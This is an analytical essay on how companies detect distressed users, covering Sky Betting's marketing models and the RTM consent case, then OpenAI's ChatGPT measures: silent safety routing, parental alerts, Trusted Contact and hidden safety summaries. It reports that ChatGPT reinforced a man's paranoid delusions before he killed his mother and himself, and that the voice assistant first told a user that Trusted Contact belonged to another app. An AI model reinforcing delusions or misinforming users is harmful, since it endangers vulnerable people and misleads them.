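A gambling site has better data for this purpose than a social network, because it records the time and size of every deposit, bet and withdrawal. Analysts look for behavioural markers, patterns of play that are more common among people whose gambling is out of control. A customer who pays in £20, loses it and pays in another £50 ten minutes later may be chasing losses, which means betting more to win back lost money. Someone who wins £300, requests a withdrawal and then cancels it to bet again had apparently decided to stop but could not. Long sessions, especially overnight,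 are also a marker.

Each of these markers can have an innocent explanation. A nurse on night shifts may gamble at four in the morning because that is when she has her break. Models therefore combine many markers into one score, and someone at the firm chooses the score at which the firm will act.

To test such a score, researchers compare it with the results of a questionnaire, often the Problem Gambling Severity Index. The index has nine questions about the past 12 months, such as whether the person has bet more than they could afford to lose. Each answer earns up to three points, and a total of eight or more out of 27 counts as problem gambling.

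Questionnaires are a sounder test than staff's hunch that the flagged customers look troubled, but they are imperfect. People who answer a survey about gambling problems may differ from people who delete it, and people who are addicted may not admit it. The questions also cover all of a person's gambling, whereas a firm has records only from its own sites. RTM mostly used Sky Betting but also gambled elsewhere, according to SCL's *High Court rules on targeting advertising to “recovering online gambling addict”* (2025), a summary from a British society for technology lawyers. Some modellers instead test against self-exclusion, counting how many flagged customers later asked the firm to ban them. That is easy to measure, but it leaves out everyone who has not yet tried to stop.

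Comparing one firm's model with another's is harder still, because the firms have no shared benchmark. Suppose a model catches 70% of problem gamblers and wrongly flags 10% of everyone else. At a casino where 10% of customers are problem gamblers, every 1,000 customers would produce 70 correct flags and 90 wrong ones, so 44% of the flags would be right. At a bingo site where only 2% are problem gamblers, the same model would produce 14 correct flags and 98 wrong ones, so 12.5% would be right. If both firms published these percentages, the casino's model would look much better, even though the two are identical. A benchmark would solve this by making every firm run its model on the same account records, with questionnaire scores attached. Firms can still announce how many customers they have contacted, but that figure has the same weakness as Facebook's count of police visits.

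Britain's Gambling Commission requires online gambling firms to monitor customers for signs of harm. Its current code lists what they must look at, including spending, time spent gambling and use of tools such as deposit limits. When a customer shows strong indicators of harm, the firm must stop marketing to them and block new bonuses. But each firm defines which indicators count as strong. These rules took effect after the period covered by RTM's claim.

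### Why the marketing models liked RTM

Sky Betting's marketing team used customers' records in propensity models, which estimated how likely a customer was to respond to a particular kind of offer. The company kept around 500 behavioural data points on each person it tracked and updated them in real time, according to evidence reported in Computer Weekly's *High Court*. Decision Marketing's *High Court rules against ‘parasitic’ online ad profiling* reports that one model predicted which bingo players would try side games, and another flagged "abnormally high activity customers" to improve the offers they got. Customers' responses went back into the models, forming a loop like the one described in the first section, with gambling revenue as the objective.

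RTM claimed that he received an average of two marketing emails a day, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Gambling with Consent* (2025). The trial judge, Mrs Justice Collins Rice, found him "highly available to, and responsive to, marketing, including while playing", as quoted in Bailiwick Express' *gambling company breached rules with parasitic email targeting*. The models had labelled him "high value", so the company marketed to him as such. The Guardian reported from documents in the case that the company was keen to "win back" his custom when he stopped using the site.

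The judge thought that RTM's responsiveness to marketing was closely linked to his problem gambling. If so, the models were detecting his addiction even though nobody had designed them to. They only needed to learn that people who deposit often and play for hours respond well to bonuses. Similarly, the bandit algorithm in the invented shop came to favour unhappy customers because they bought more.

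Sky Betting's witnesses accepted that some of the marketing team's most attractive customers might also be those most at risk. A marketing analyst will welcome five deposits in an evening as a sign of enthusiasm, while a safer-gambling analyst will worry that the same customer is chasing losses. When both teams' scores rise with the amount of play, the heaviest players end up near the top of both lists, and the firm needs a rule for which score takes priority.

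### Triggers that RTM could not reach

Sky Betting had such a rule. The company would stop marketing to customers who crossed certain financial triggers, however valuable they were. But the judge found that these triggers were "beyond the realistically possible reach of a man of the claimant's modest means". He was already spending all the money he could get hold of, and more.

Three invented customers show how a trigger based on a fixed sum can go wrong.

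| Customer | Monthly take-home pay | Monthly losses | Share of pay lost | Marketing stops at £5,000 lost | Marketing stops at £2,000 lost | Marketing stops at £1,000 lost | Marketing stops at 25% of pay lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | £1,900 | £1,700 | 89% | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Carol | £12,000 | £2,500 | 21% | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Dev | £2,500 | £50 | 2% | No | No | No | No |

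A £5,000 trigger protects nobody here, and Ben could not reach it without borrowing. With a £2,000 trigger, the firm stops marketing to Carol, who can afford her losses, but continues marketing to Ben, who cannot. With a £1,000 trigger, it stops marketing to both. Only the trigger based on pay picks out Ben alone, but to use it the firm would have to know what he earns. It could ask for payslips or buy credit data, which many customers would resent, and it would then hold more information that a marketing team might want.

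The choice of trigger also affects revenue. If marketing increases each customer's losses by 10%, the firm makes an extra £425 a month from the three of them with the £5,000 trigger, but only £5, all of it from Dev, with the £1,000 trigger. The £5,000 trigger puts revenue ahead of safety for every customer in the table, without anyone at the firm having to write that down.

The same point holds for a risk score expressed as a probability. Say that marketing to a customer gains the firm an amount g, and does harm worth h if the customer is a problem gambler, which has probability p. If the firm counts each pound of harm to a customer as equal to w pounds of its own money, it should stop marketing when

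w × p × h > g, or in other words when p > g / (w × h).

The right-hand side is the threshold. With g at £100 and h at £1,000, a firm that weighs a pound of harm to its customers equally with a pound of its own income (w = 1) would stop marketing to anyone with at least a 10% chance of being a problem gambler. If it waits until the chance is 90%, it is acting as though w were about 0.11, counting a pound of harm to a customer as 11p of its own income. Even if its managers have never discussed w, an auditor could estimate it from the threshold and rough figures for the gain and the harm.

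This is why setting a threshold amounts to choosing an objective. A company can truthfully tell a regulator that its harm detector overrides marketing, even if it has set the threshold at a level where that almost never happens.

There is no proof that Sky Betting did this on purpose. Fixed sums are simple to administer, and a company might set them high only to avoid annoying wealthy customers. In September 2024 the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, reprimanded Sky Betting on a separate matter, for processing people's data through advertising cookies without their consent for seven weeks in early 2023. The regulator found no evidence that the company had deliberately targeted vulnerable gamblers. After the High Court ruling, Sky Betting said it had significantly changed its controls over the previous six years.

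A regulator can take some of this choice away from firms. In February 2025 the Gambling Commission lowered its threshold for financial checks to £150 in net deposits over 30 days. Once a customer passes that threshold, the firm must check public records for signs of financial trouble, such as bankruptcy. A man on modest wages can easily reach that figure. But he may lose most of his pay for a long time before anything appears in a public record, so the check could still find nothing.

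### The High Court on consent under compulsion

The triggers kept the marketing going, but the deciding question at trial was whether RTM had agreed to it. Companies need a person's consent to place advertising cookies on their device and to send them direct marketing. That consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous.

Collins Rice considered what RTM had in mind when he agreed, how far the choice was his own, and what evidence the company could produce. RTM had clicked "accept and close" without thinking and had not read the terms. She accepted that he had the legal capacity to consent, and that at some level he wanted the marketing and perhaps craved it. But she found that his consent came from his compulsion and was not free enough to be valid. She therefore concluded that the cookies, the profiling and the marketing had been unlawful. She limited the decision to his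 circumstances and to that period, and noted that the industry had since changed its practices.

As SCL explains, the judge used the word "parasitic" as a technical description of the profiling, not as an insult to the company. The profiling depended on the data collection before it and the marketing after it, so it had no separate purpose and no legal basis of its own. Several headlines made the ruling sound harsher by quoting the word.

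Her reasoning is strongest on the link between the consent and the marketing. The law requires consent so that people can control what others do with their data. If a craving to gamble makes someone click whatever button lets them play, the click is poor evidence of control, and the marketing that follows works on the same craving. She also observed that a gambling firm doesn't have to market to its customers to let them gamble, but chooses to for commercial reasons. If a business chooses an optional activity that is dangerous for some of its customers, there is a good case for making the business, rather than the addict, bear the risk that some of the consent it collects is worthless.

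She also rejected Sky Betting's argument that RTM must have noticed how closely the marketing was tailored to him. She accepted that he was "genuinely astounded" to learn how extensive and sophisticated the tailoring was, and even that it existed. Given that finding, the influence was covert under the working definition, because RTM could see that the emails were advertisements but did not know that the company was using his worst behaviour to decide what to send him.

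### The Court of Appeal on outward action

Three appeal judges unanimously overturned the decision. According to the official summary of the Court of Appeal's *RTM v Bonne Terre Ltd* (2026), the test of consent is objective. The company must show that the person signified agreement by a statement or clear action, and that this was free, specific, informed and unambiguous. A court judges this from what the person did and the context in which they did it. Whether the particular person was vulnerable or less able to choose freely is not relevant to consent.

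On that test, RTM had agreed to direct marketing. Lopez (2026), a partner at Wiggin, the law firm that represented Sky Betting in the appeal, writes in *Court of Appeal clears the water for gambling marketers* that he most likely did so by ticking a box on 26 July 2017. The judges also found the trial procedurally unfair. RTM had argued that he did not consent, not that he had consented in an impaired state, so the company had no proper chance to answer the point on which it lost. They also held that Collins Rice was not entitled to find that the company had used cookies to send RTM personalised marketing, and was wrong to treat its profiling as necessarily unlawful.

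The best argument for the objective test is that a company can comply with it. Under the High Court's approach, any customer might turn out years later to have had a hidden condition that made their consent invalid, and no consent form could remove that risk. Lord Justice Warby, who gave the lead judgment, pointed out that the problem would extend far beyond gambling, for instance to sellers of alcohol and to any business with a customer who was secretly acting under duress. It would also be odd for the law to treat a man as able to place a £500 bet but unable to consent to emails about betting.

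A subjective test could make the problem worse. If consent were valid only when the customer was in a fit state to give it, firms would have a legal reason to monitor everyone's mental state more closely. They would then have more of the estimates that help a marketing team decide when to pressure someone.

The Court of Appeal held that a company's knowledge is irrelevant to whether a customer gave consent. It rejected a submission from Sky Betting itself and the Information Commissioner that knowledge should count. A firm could therefore be certain that a customer was an addict and still have his valid consent to receive bonuses. SBC News' *Sky Betting and Gaming data consent case to return to High Court* interpreted the decision more narrowly, to mean that Sky Betting could not have known that RTM's gambling affected his consent.

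The Court of Appeal has the better argument on consent, because whether a person has agreed to something does not depend on what somebody else knows. But Collins Rice was right that something can be badly wrong with marketing that a person has agreed to, and another rule is needed if consent law cannot deal with it.

### Whether the marketing was fair

Fairness is the most likely candidate. Data protection law requires companies to use personal data fairly even when they have consent. Warby suggested someone might argue it was unfair to process a customer's data if the company "knew or should have known" about a condition that overbore the customer's will. Three other lawyers, Leiu, Corner and Mant, also conclude that vulnerability may still matter to fairness if the company knew or should have known about it. RTM's claims that Sky Betting treated him unfairly, and broke other data protection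 principles, are going back to the High Court for trial before a different judge.

Much will depend on the words "should have known". If only actual knowledge counted, a firm would be safest with a poor detector or a very high threshold for flagging customers, because it would rarely know that anyone was in trouble. The wider wording lets a court ask what the firm would have found if it had looked properly. RTM can argue that Sky Betting had his deposits, his hours of play and his responses to every offer, and analysed them closely enough to decide that he was valuable. The company can answer that it did not know his wages, and that a man losing the whole of a small salary may look, from his account alone, like a better-paid customer who can afford the losses.

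A recent negligence case may not help RTM. On 13 November 2026 the High Court dismissed a claim against Betfair by the widow of Luke Ashton, a gambling addict who killed himself. Betfair and Sky Betting have the same owner, Flutter. The judge refused to turn the regulator's code into a duty of care (Tupikova, 2026, *High Court Dismisses Ashton Negligence Claim Against Betfair*). One gambling lawyer believes the ruling matters mainly because it narrows when a firm can be held to have known about a customer's disorder (Evans, 2026, *Ashton suicide ruling narrows route to negligence claims against gambling operators*). She is a partner at Wiggin, so her reading is the one gambling firms would prefer. Fairness in data law is a different test from negligence, and the judge in RTM's case could take a broader view of what a company ought to notice.

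No report of the new trial had appeared by early December 2026. The consent ruling may not be final, because on 28 September the Supreme Court gave RTM permission to appeal in part. The UK Supreme Court's *Hestview Limited and another (Respondents) v RTM (Appellant)* (2026) lists the three issues he raised: whether consent is purely objective, whether the Court of Appeal treated him unfairly by deciding a point without hearing from him on it, and when the Court of Appeal can send a case back to a different judge. The summary does not specify which of these the Supreme Court will hear.

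If RTM wins on fairness, he will still have to prove that the marketing caused him to lose money. SBC News puts his losses at £45,000, but no court has decided how much of that he would have kept without the emails. The number of emails he received doesn't show this, because a company that markets most to its heaviest gamblers will send them more emails whether or not the emails make them gamble more. One way to find out would be to compare similar customers whom the company had randomly stopped emailing with those it continued to email.

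## ChatGPT: detecting distress, rerouting conversations and alerting others

RTM's case may depend on what Sky Betting should have worked out from his deposits. In August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old Californian who had killed himself made a more direct accusation against OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. His mother, Maria Raine, complained that ChatGPT "doesn't do anything" even though "it knows that he's suicidal with a plan", as eWeek reported in *ChatGPT Now Has Safety Features For Teens*.

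By the end of September, OpenAI was moving some emotional conversations to a different model and offering alerts to parents. In May 2026 it added alerts to a friend or relative whom an adult user chooses, and short notes about risk that carry over from one conversation to the next.

### Why OpenAI began to act

The same week as the Raines' lawsuit, The Wall Street Journal reported that a 56-year-old man had killed his mother and himself after ChatGPT reinforced his paranoid delusions, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis*. ChatGPT already directed suicidal users to crisis lines, but OpenAI, citing their privacy, did not refer them to the police.

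Perhaps the best argument for monitoring comes from a family that chose not to sue. Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old health policy analyst, died by suicide in February 2025. Her parents knew that she was anxious, slept badly and had begun to speak of depression, but NPR reported in *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) that neither they nor her best friend nor her therapist knew she was suicidal. She had told ChatGPT, which acted as a "therapist" called Harry, during months of conversation that ran to nearly 1,800 pages. ChatGPT recommended a crisis line, and nobody knows whether she called it.

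In a case like hers, the company holds the only evidence that someone is in danger. Facebook could have left a despairing post alone, but a chatbot has to reply, and any reply may affect a suicidal person. If OpenAI chose not to detect distress, ChatGPT would still talk to Rottenberg every night, but without taking her condition into account.

The main argument against alerting others is that people may confide in a chatbot because they expect it to tell nobody. Vaile Wright, a psychologist at the American Psychological Association, told NPR that many people feel they would burden others with their struggles, while a chatbot is free, always available and nonjudgmental. If Rottenberg had known that Harry might contact her mother, she might have got help in time, or she might have kept her thoughts to herself.

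Lawsuits push companies to flag more users as suicidal. Many AI companies now face claims from families who say a chatbot led a relative to suicide or supported them in it, and some American states require crisis procedures for certain chatbots. A missed case can end in court, whereas someone wrongly flagged as suicidal has usually suffered nothing worth suing over. A company that wanted only to limit its legal risk would therefore flag too many people.

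OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates how many users show signs of trouble in a given week. The head counts in the table assume 900 million weekly users, the figure NPR used.

| Signs in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Users at that rate | Share of messages | Reduction in undesired replies, GPT-5 against GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
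| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1,350,000 | 0.05% | 52% |
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 630,000 | 0.01% | 39% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1,350,000 | 0.03% | 42% |

Some people belong in more than one row, so the rows do not add up to a total. The estimates are also less reliable than they look, because they depend on the same kind of detection they are meant to justify. If OpenAI's software wrongly marked 0.05% of users as suicidal, those mistakes would make up a third of the 0.15%. OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change such figures a lot. Even a tenth of the estimate would still be 135,000 people a week.

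The last column comes from psychiatrists and psychologists who compared more than 1,800 replies from an updated GPT-5 and earlier models, including GPT-4o, the older model that many users preferred. They agreed on whether a reply was acceptable only 71% to 77% of the time, so for roughly one reply in four the software had no settled professional opinion to follow.

### Switching models in mid-conversation

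OpenAI announced its first new measure on 2 September, in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025). ChatGPT already had a router, software that chooses between a quick model and a slower "reasoning" model. OpenAI said the router would soon send some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model, for instance when it detected signs of acute distress, "regardless of which model a person first selected". In the company's tests, reasoning models followed safety rules more consistently.

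The router began doing this in the last week of September. Many users who noticed were attached to GPT-4o, which OpenAI had removed in August when it launched GPT-5, then brought back after protests, as Wu (2026) recounts in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*. These users found that another model was answering some of their messages. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* describes many paying customers as furious.

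Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, responded that the system might switch models when a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics" (quoted in Willison, 2025). He said that the system selected a model for each message separately, that any switch was temporary, and that ChatGPT would name the active model if the user asked.

But users had to suspect a switch before they would think to ask. One wrote on OpenAI's forum, in *Complaints about secretly switching models*, that the screen still displayed "GPT-4o" after the switch to GPT-5. Another, who had learned about "safety routing" from customer support, asked whether OpenAI would add a way to opt out (*GPT model switching and lock to "restricted version of GPT‑5" without consent?*). A user who asks "which model are you?" also isn't told the more personal fact that software has just judged their message to be emotional.

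To find out what set off the router, a pseudonymous user, Lex (2025), examined 48 exchanges with a ChatGPT persona called Nexus in *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, using technical data that named the model behind each reply. The chosen model answered when Lex asked ChatGPT to distil its last reply, but a model labelled "gpt-5-chat-safety" answered when Lex said "That's amazing, Nexus" before making the same request. Other cheerful or affectionate messages had the same effect.

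One person's 48 exchanges cannot show how often the router made such switches, and Lex overstates the case by calling the evidence irrefutable. Lex also accuses OpenAI of contradicting its announcement, which Lex reads as limiting routing to acute distress, but the announcement gave acute distress only as an example of a sensitive conversation. Still, a reader worried about privacy would probably have understood it to mean that OpenAI would step in during a crisis, and would not have expected it to react to a compliment.

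There is some reason to think the switch made people safer. In the clinicians' comparison, the updated GPT-5 gave 52% fewer undesired replies than GPT-4o in hard conversations about suicide and self-harm. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports a separate test that ran GPT-4o and two newer, smaller models through 14 emotionally difficult conversations, five times each. Users had called the newer models cold, but the difference it found was in how the models balanced caution against engagement, including how early they detected a crisis. Neither test covered the switch itself. A person who confides in one model and gets a reply in another's voice may feel rebuffed, and the router made this most likely right after they had said something personal.

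Under the working definition, the influence was covert for anyone who did not suspect a switch. The general announcement did not change that, because it could not show them which of their replies came from another model, or why. Still, OpenAI seems to have intended to protect users. It had little to gain commercially from annoying its paying customers, some of whom accused it of treating adults like children, according to a report carried by BusinessGhana. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) records that in October Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledged that the company had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of caution over mental health. He promised a new version that could behave more like GPT-4o for those who wanted it.

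OpenAI renewed the dispute over GPT-4o when it retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026. Wu studied 61,846 public posts from the campaign to keep it, written between August 2025 and March 2026. The campaigners wanted continued access to the model, but they also discussed how its behaviour had changed and how OpenAI had managed it.

### Alerts to parents

Parental alerts are easier for the parent to notice than rerouting. They work only if the parent and teenager have both agreed to link their accounts. If OpenAI's software detects signs that the teenager may be thinking of self-harm, a small team of trained people reviews the case. If they find signs of acute distress, OpenAI contacts the parent by email, text message and phone notification. When it launched the alerts in *Introducing parental controls* (2025), OpenAI admitted that some would be false alarms but argued that this was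 better than staying silent.

According to OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, parents may now also receive alerts about signs of disordered eating and about accounts that OpenAI has closed over conversations about violence. OpenAI is gradually introducing further alerts about violence. Each alert briefly describes the concern but never includes the conversation.

The alerts are on by default once the accounts are linked. A teenager can unlink the accounts at any time, but OpenAI then tells the parent, so it is hard to refuse the alerts discreetly. In its description of the process, OpenAI does not mention warning the teenager before an alert goes out. The teenager knows that alerts are possible, but may learn of a particular one only when a parent brings it up.

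Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes a test, run in August and September 2026, of whether the alerts arrive. The testers used more than a dozen new teenage accounts, each linked to a parent account, and played four invented teenagers: one suicidal, one harming herself and two with eating disorders. Their conversations with ChatGPT lasted from under five minutes to an hour, and they were explicit about the teenagers' problems from the first few exchanges. No parent account received an alert.

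The institute did receive four alerts from two other accounts, on which it had been running hundreds of test prompts for weeks. Two arrived before OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for teenagers on 18 August, one three hours and the other three days after the first serious disclosure. The two after the launch arrived within an hour. None of the alerts showed when the conversation had taken place.

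The institute concludes that alerts seem to depend on a long history of worrying conversations rather than on how serious any one conversation is. That would be a major flaw, since a teenager who had used ChatGPT only for homework would get no protection in their first crisis. But the evidence is thin, because the new accounts were on the free plan and the accounts that produced alerts were paid, so the plan could have made the difference. OpenAI told the institute that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work, but some test accounts had been linked for longer and still produced no alerts, so the delay cannot explain every failure.

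Whatever the cause, parents who rely on the alerts should not assume that their child is safe because they haven't received one. The Youth AI Safety Institute rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18, though its funding would, if anything, give it a motive to be lenient. The institute belongs to Common Sense Media, an American children's charity, and takes money from some of the companies whose products it evaluates, according to its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026).

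One of the invented teenagers in the test also shows why more alerts would not always be better. Amara, who is 14 and suicidal, lives with an abusive father and tells ChatGPT that he would react violently if it contacted him. The missing alert counts as a failure in the test, but if Amara were real, alerting her father might have put her in more danger, and a careful reviewer might have decided against it. But the other three cases produced no alerts either, so there is no reason to think a reviewer made that decision here.

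### A contact chosen in advance

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an opt-in feature, launched on 7 May, that lets adult users choose someone to be told about a crisis. The user names one adult, who gets an invitation explaining the role and has a week to accept. Either of them can end the arrangement later.

Suppose Anna, from the first section, has named her sister as the person to alert. The software detects that Anna may be talking about suicide in a way that suggests serious danger. ChatGPT tells her that it may notify her sister, encourages her to get in touch first and suggests ways to begin. Trained reviewers then look at the conversation, and OpenAI aims to complete this review in under an hour. If they share the concern, her sister gets a short message saying that suicide came up in a worrying way and asking her to check on Anna. The message doesn't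 quote the conversation, and it warns that the system may be wrong about how Anna feels.

OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* promises that no reviewer will see a conversation and no alert will go out unless the user has first received a warning. Anna can therefore say that she was quoting a song, or call her sister before an alert goes out. She can also remove her sister as a contact, but OpenAI does not say whether doing so after the warning would stop an alert already under review. The promise covers only this kind of review, and OpenAI's staff can read conversations for other reasons, such as investigating abuse of the service (OpenAI).

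Of OpenAI's four measures, this one is the furthest from manipulation. Anna agrees to it while she is well, knows when it is happening, and chooses who is alerted. None of this was true of Facebook's police visits. But the measure can't help people who haven't set it up, and they may include those who most need it.

In September 2026 an NPR reporter, Rhitu Chatterjee, looked into whether users know that Trusted Contact exists. She, her editor and several other users she asked had never heard about it from ChatGPT. A colleague then opened a new account, and the set-up process did not mention the feature. When the colleague asked ChatGPT's voice assistant about it, the assistant suggested that she was thinking of another app, then corrected itself when Chatterjee insisted. OpenAI said that Trusted Contact did not yet work with voice. The company also said that it had seen "good adoption" but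 would not give a number (NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026)).

A handful of journalists is a small sample, but OpenAI's account supports their complaint. The company told NPR that ChatGPT "may" suggest setting up a contact when it detects that someone is struggling with suicidal thoughts. By then it may be too late, because the other person has to accept the invitation first and may not see it until the next morning. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that it would be ideal to offer the feature to all users before any emergency.

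People who have been suicidal seem to agree with her. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist whose charity runs support groups for them, held focus groups earlier in the year about how chatbots could help. The participants wanted to choose a contact in advance, "while they were thinking clearly". But they already knew from experience that talking to someone helps. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic at the University of Alabama, expects more reluctance from people who have never told anyone about their suicidal thoughts, since many of them believe others would be better off without them. Sophie Rottenberg might well have left the setting off.

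### Notes that follow the user

On 14 May 2026, a week after launching Trusted Contact, OpenAI described the safety summary in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026). Users do not have to turn this measure on. A safety summary is a short factual note, written by a specially trained model, about something in an earlier conversation that may matter for safety later. If Anna writes on Monday that she wants to die, and on Thursday opens a new chat to ask about medicines, her question may look harmless by itself. The note lets ChatGPT treat it more carefully, for instance by leaving out dangerous details or steering her towards help.

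Other chatbots also did worse in long conversations. For its *AI Risk Assessment*, published in November 2025, Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Meta AI with teenage accounts. The chatbots often responded suitably to clear signs of trouble in brief exchanges, but in longer ones they lost track of earlier hints and their safeguards weakened. Common Sense Media judged all four unsafe for supporting teenagers' mental health. These results suggest that Anthropic and Google had the same problem that OpenAI's notes are supposed to solve, although the test does not show what the companies did internally with signs of distress.

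OpenAI limits the notes to suicide, self-harm and harm to others. It says it keeps them "only for a limited time" but doesn't specify how long. It also says ChatGPT uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. OpenAI may later extend the method to other dangers, such as biological weapons and hacking.

The company's own tests of difficult cases produced these results:

| What OpenAI measured | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
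|---|---|---|
| Improvement in safe responses within one long conversation | 50% | 16% |
| Improvement in safe responses across several conversations | 39% | 52% |

Only the second row concerns what the notes are for, since ChatGPT can look back over its current conversation without them. The percentages are hard to interpret because OpenAI does not give a starting point. If they are relative increases, a 39% improvement could mean going from 50% safe responses to about 70%, which would leave three dangerous cases in ten badly handled, or from 70% to 97%, which would be excellent.

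OpenAI also scored the notes in more than 4,000 evaluations. They averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy, so they nearly always dealt with the right subject but were less reliable about what the user had said. An average of 4.34 could mean that two notes in three had a small flaw that lost them one point. If the scale runs from one to five, it could also mean that five notes in six were perfect and the sixth was completely wrong. A completely wrong note could do the user more harm than a small flaw. If Anna was writing a short story on Monday and the note records that she wants to die, ChatGPT may refuse to answer an ordinary question from her on Thursday.

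She would have trouble finding out why. ChatGPT's ordinary memory, which it uses to personalise answers, comes with a summary that users can read, correct and delete (OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*). The same guide describes safety uses as "separate from personalization controls" and lists no way to view, correct or delete a safety summary. The safety uses continue when a user turns memory off. They also continue in temporary chats, which do not appear in the user's history, even with personalisation turned off (OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*).

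The remaining option is a formal request. OpenAI's *California privacy rights reporting* (2026) says that people can ask to see, correct or delete their personal data through an online portal. In 2024 the company received 1,633,986 requests for access and refused 534, but it counts a request as completed even if it supplied only part of the data. Safety summaries did not exist in 2024, and OpenAI does not say whether a request made today would return one.

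It makes sense not to offer a delete button, because someone planning to hurt themselves or another person could use it just before asking for dangerous information. But that is no reason to stop Anna from reading the note or adding that she was writing a story. If OpenAI worries that people will lie, it could keep her correction next to the original note and let the model weigh both.

OpenAI also tested whether the notes made ordinary conversations worse, and found that users had no meaningful preference between replies with and without them. The result is reassuring for most people, but the test could not show much about the rare user with a false note, whose bad experience would barely affect the average.

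The four measures treat the user very differently:

| Measure | Does the user learn of it at the time? | Does a person check first? | Can the user refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerouting, as tested in September 2025 | Only by asking which model is active | No | No |
| Parental alert | OpenAI describes no warning | Yes, for self-harm and disordered eating | Yes, by unlinking, but the parent is told |
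| Trusted Contact | Yes, before any review | Yes | Yes, it is off by default |
| Safety summary | OpenAI describes no notice | OpenAI describes no check | No |

The measures that alert another person have human checks, which makes sense because a mistaken alert can do obvious damage. The two that change only ChatGPT's answers have no human check, and users can't refuse them. OpenAI may consider mistakes in these two measures too small to matter, but it probably makes far more of them than mistaken alerts.

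### Seven wrong flags for every right one

Take 1,000,000 users, of whom 0.15% are at risk, in line with OpenAI's estimate for suicidal planning. Assume that a detector has a sensitivity of 90%, meaning that it flags nine in ten of the people at risk, and a specificity of 99%, meaning that it correctly leaves alone 99 in every 100 of the others. These two figures are invented, and fairly generous. Then:

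people at risk = 1,000,000 × 0.15% = 1,500

correct flags = 1,500 × 90% = 1,350

wrong flags = 998,500 × 1% = 9,985

share of flags that are correct = 1,350 / (1,350 + 9,985) ≈ 12%

The detector misses 150 people at risk, and about seven of every eight people it flags are not at risk. For at least half of its flags to be right, it could wrongly flag no more than about one in 740 people who are not at risk. OpenAI accepts the general point and compares its task to testing for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones.

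The odds are worse for a system that judges single messages, as the router did. OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts. With the same detector, a million messages would produce 450 correct flags and 9,995 wrong ones, so only about 4% of flags would be correct. The router was looking for sensitive topics in general, which are much more common, so more of its flags were presumably correct. But a correct flag meant only that someone had raised an emotional subject, which is a weak reason to treat them like a person in crisis.

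Human review makes flags much more reliable. If reviewers confirmed 95% of the correct flags among the million users and dismissed 90% of the wrong ones, about 1,280 correct and 1,000 wrong flags would remain, so 56% would be right instead of 12%. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* says the company uses human reviewers for threats of violence because software can detect signs of concern without identifying what the user meant. But review also means that strangers read the private conversations of nearly 10,000 people who were never in danger. With Trusted Contact, at least, those people have signed up and get a warning first.

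A detector that is usually wrong may still be worth using. When 12% of flags are correct, an intervention does more good than harm if the benefit to one person at risk is more than about 7.4 times the harm to one person who is not. Showing a helpline or giving a slightly more careful answer easily meets this test, because it does almost no harm to someone who doesn't need it. Alerting a relative can cause a family row or violate someone's privacy, so it should require a higher share of correct flags, which the reviewers are meant to provide.

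Hiding the intervention changes this calculation. If ChatGPT shows a helpline to a nurse who was asking about a patient, she sees that it has misunderstood her. She can say so and get a proper answer, and her reaction gives OpenAI evidence that the flag was wrong. If ChatGPT silently gives her a more guarded answer, she may conclude that the subject is more dangerous than it is, or that no better information exists. She has no reason to complain, because she doesn't know that anything happened. OpenAI then gets almost no evidence of the 9,985 wrong flags, and could easily believe that its detector works well.

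A notice could harm some people, such as a man who believes that unseen forces are reading his thoughts and is then told that software has assessed his mental state. That risk may justify not telling him during the conversation, but it is a poor reason not to tell everyone else, or to leave him with no way of finding out once he has recovered. Trusted Contact shows that OpenAI is willing to tell users when it thinks they are suicidal.

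Since most wrongly flagged users cannot report the mistake, outsiders depend on OpenAI for figures on these errors. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company plans to publish a Community Safety Report in 2027. If it gives only the number of alerts sent, it will have the same weakness as Facebook's count of police visits. To judge the detectors, readers would also need to know how many flags the reviewers dismissed and how often the hidden measures changed an answer for someone who was not at risk. ChatGPT also carries advertising. OpenAI says it does not share conversations with advertisers, but an outside auditor would want to check what else can use the detectors' estimates.

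## Business uses of what distressed people disclose

When OpenAI launched Trusted Contact in May 2026, it had been testing advertisements in ChatGPT for three months and had promised to keep them away from conversations about mental health. Three other organisations, the first of them a charity, had already found a business use for what people told them in private, often when those people were struggling. Each had also promised to respect some limit.

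### Crisis Text Line and its offshoot

Crisis Text Line is an American charity whose trained volunteers text with people in crisis. It launched in 2013 and had handled 219 million messages by early 2022, according to *Suicide hotline ends data sharing with own for-profit after ethics concerns* in Becker's Hospital Review. When more people write in than the volunteers can answer, software analyses their opening messages and moves the people who seem to be in the most physical danger to the front of the queue.

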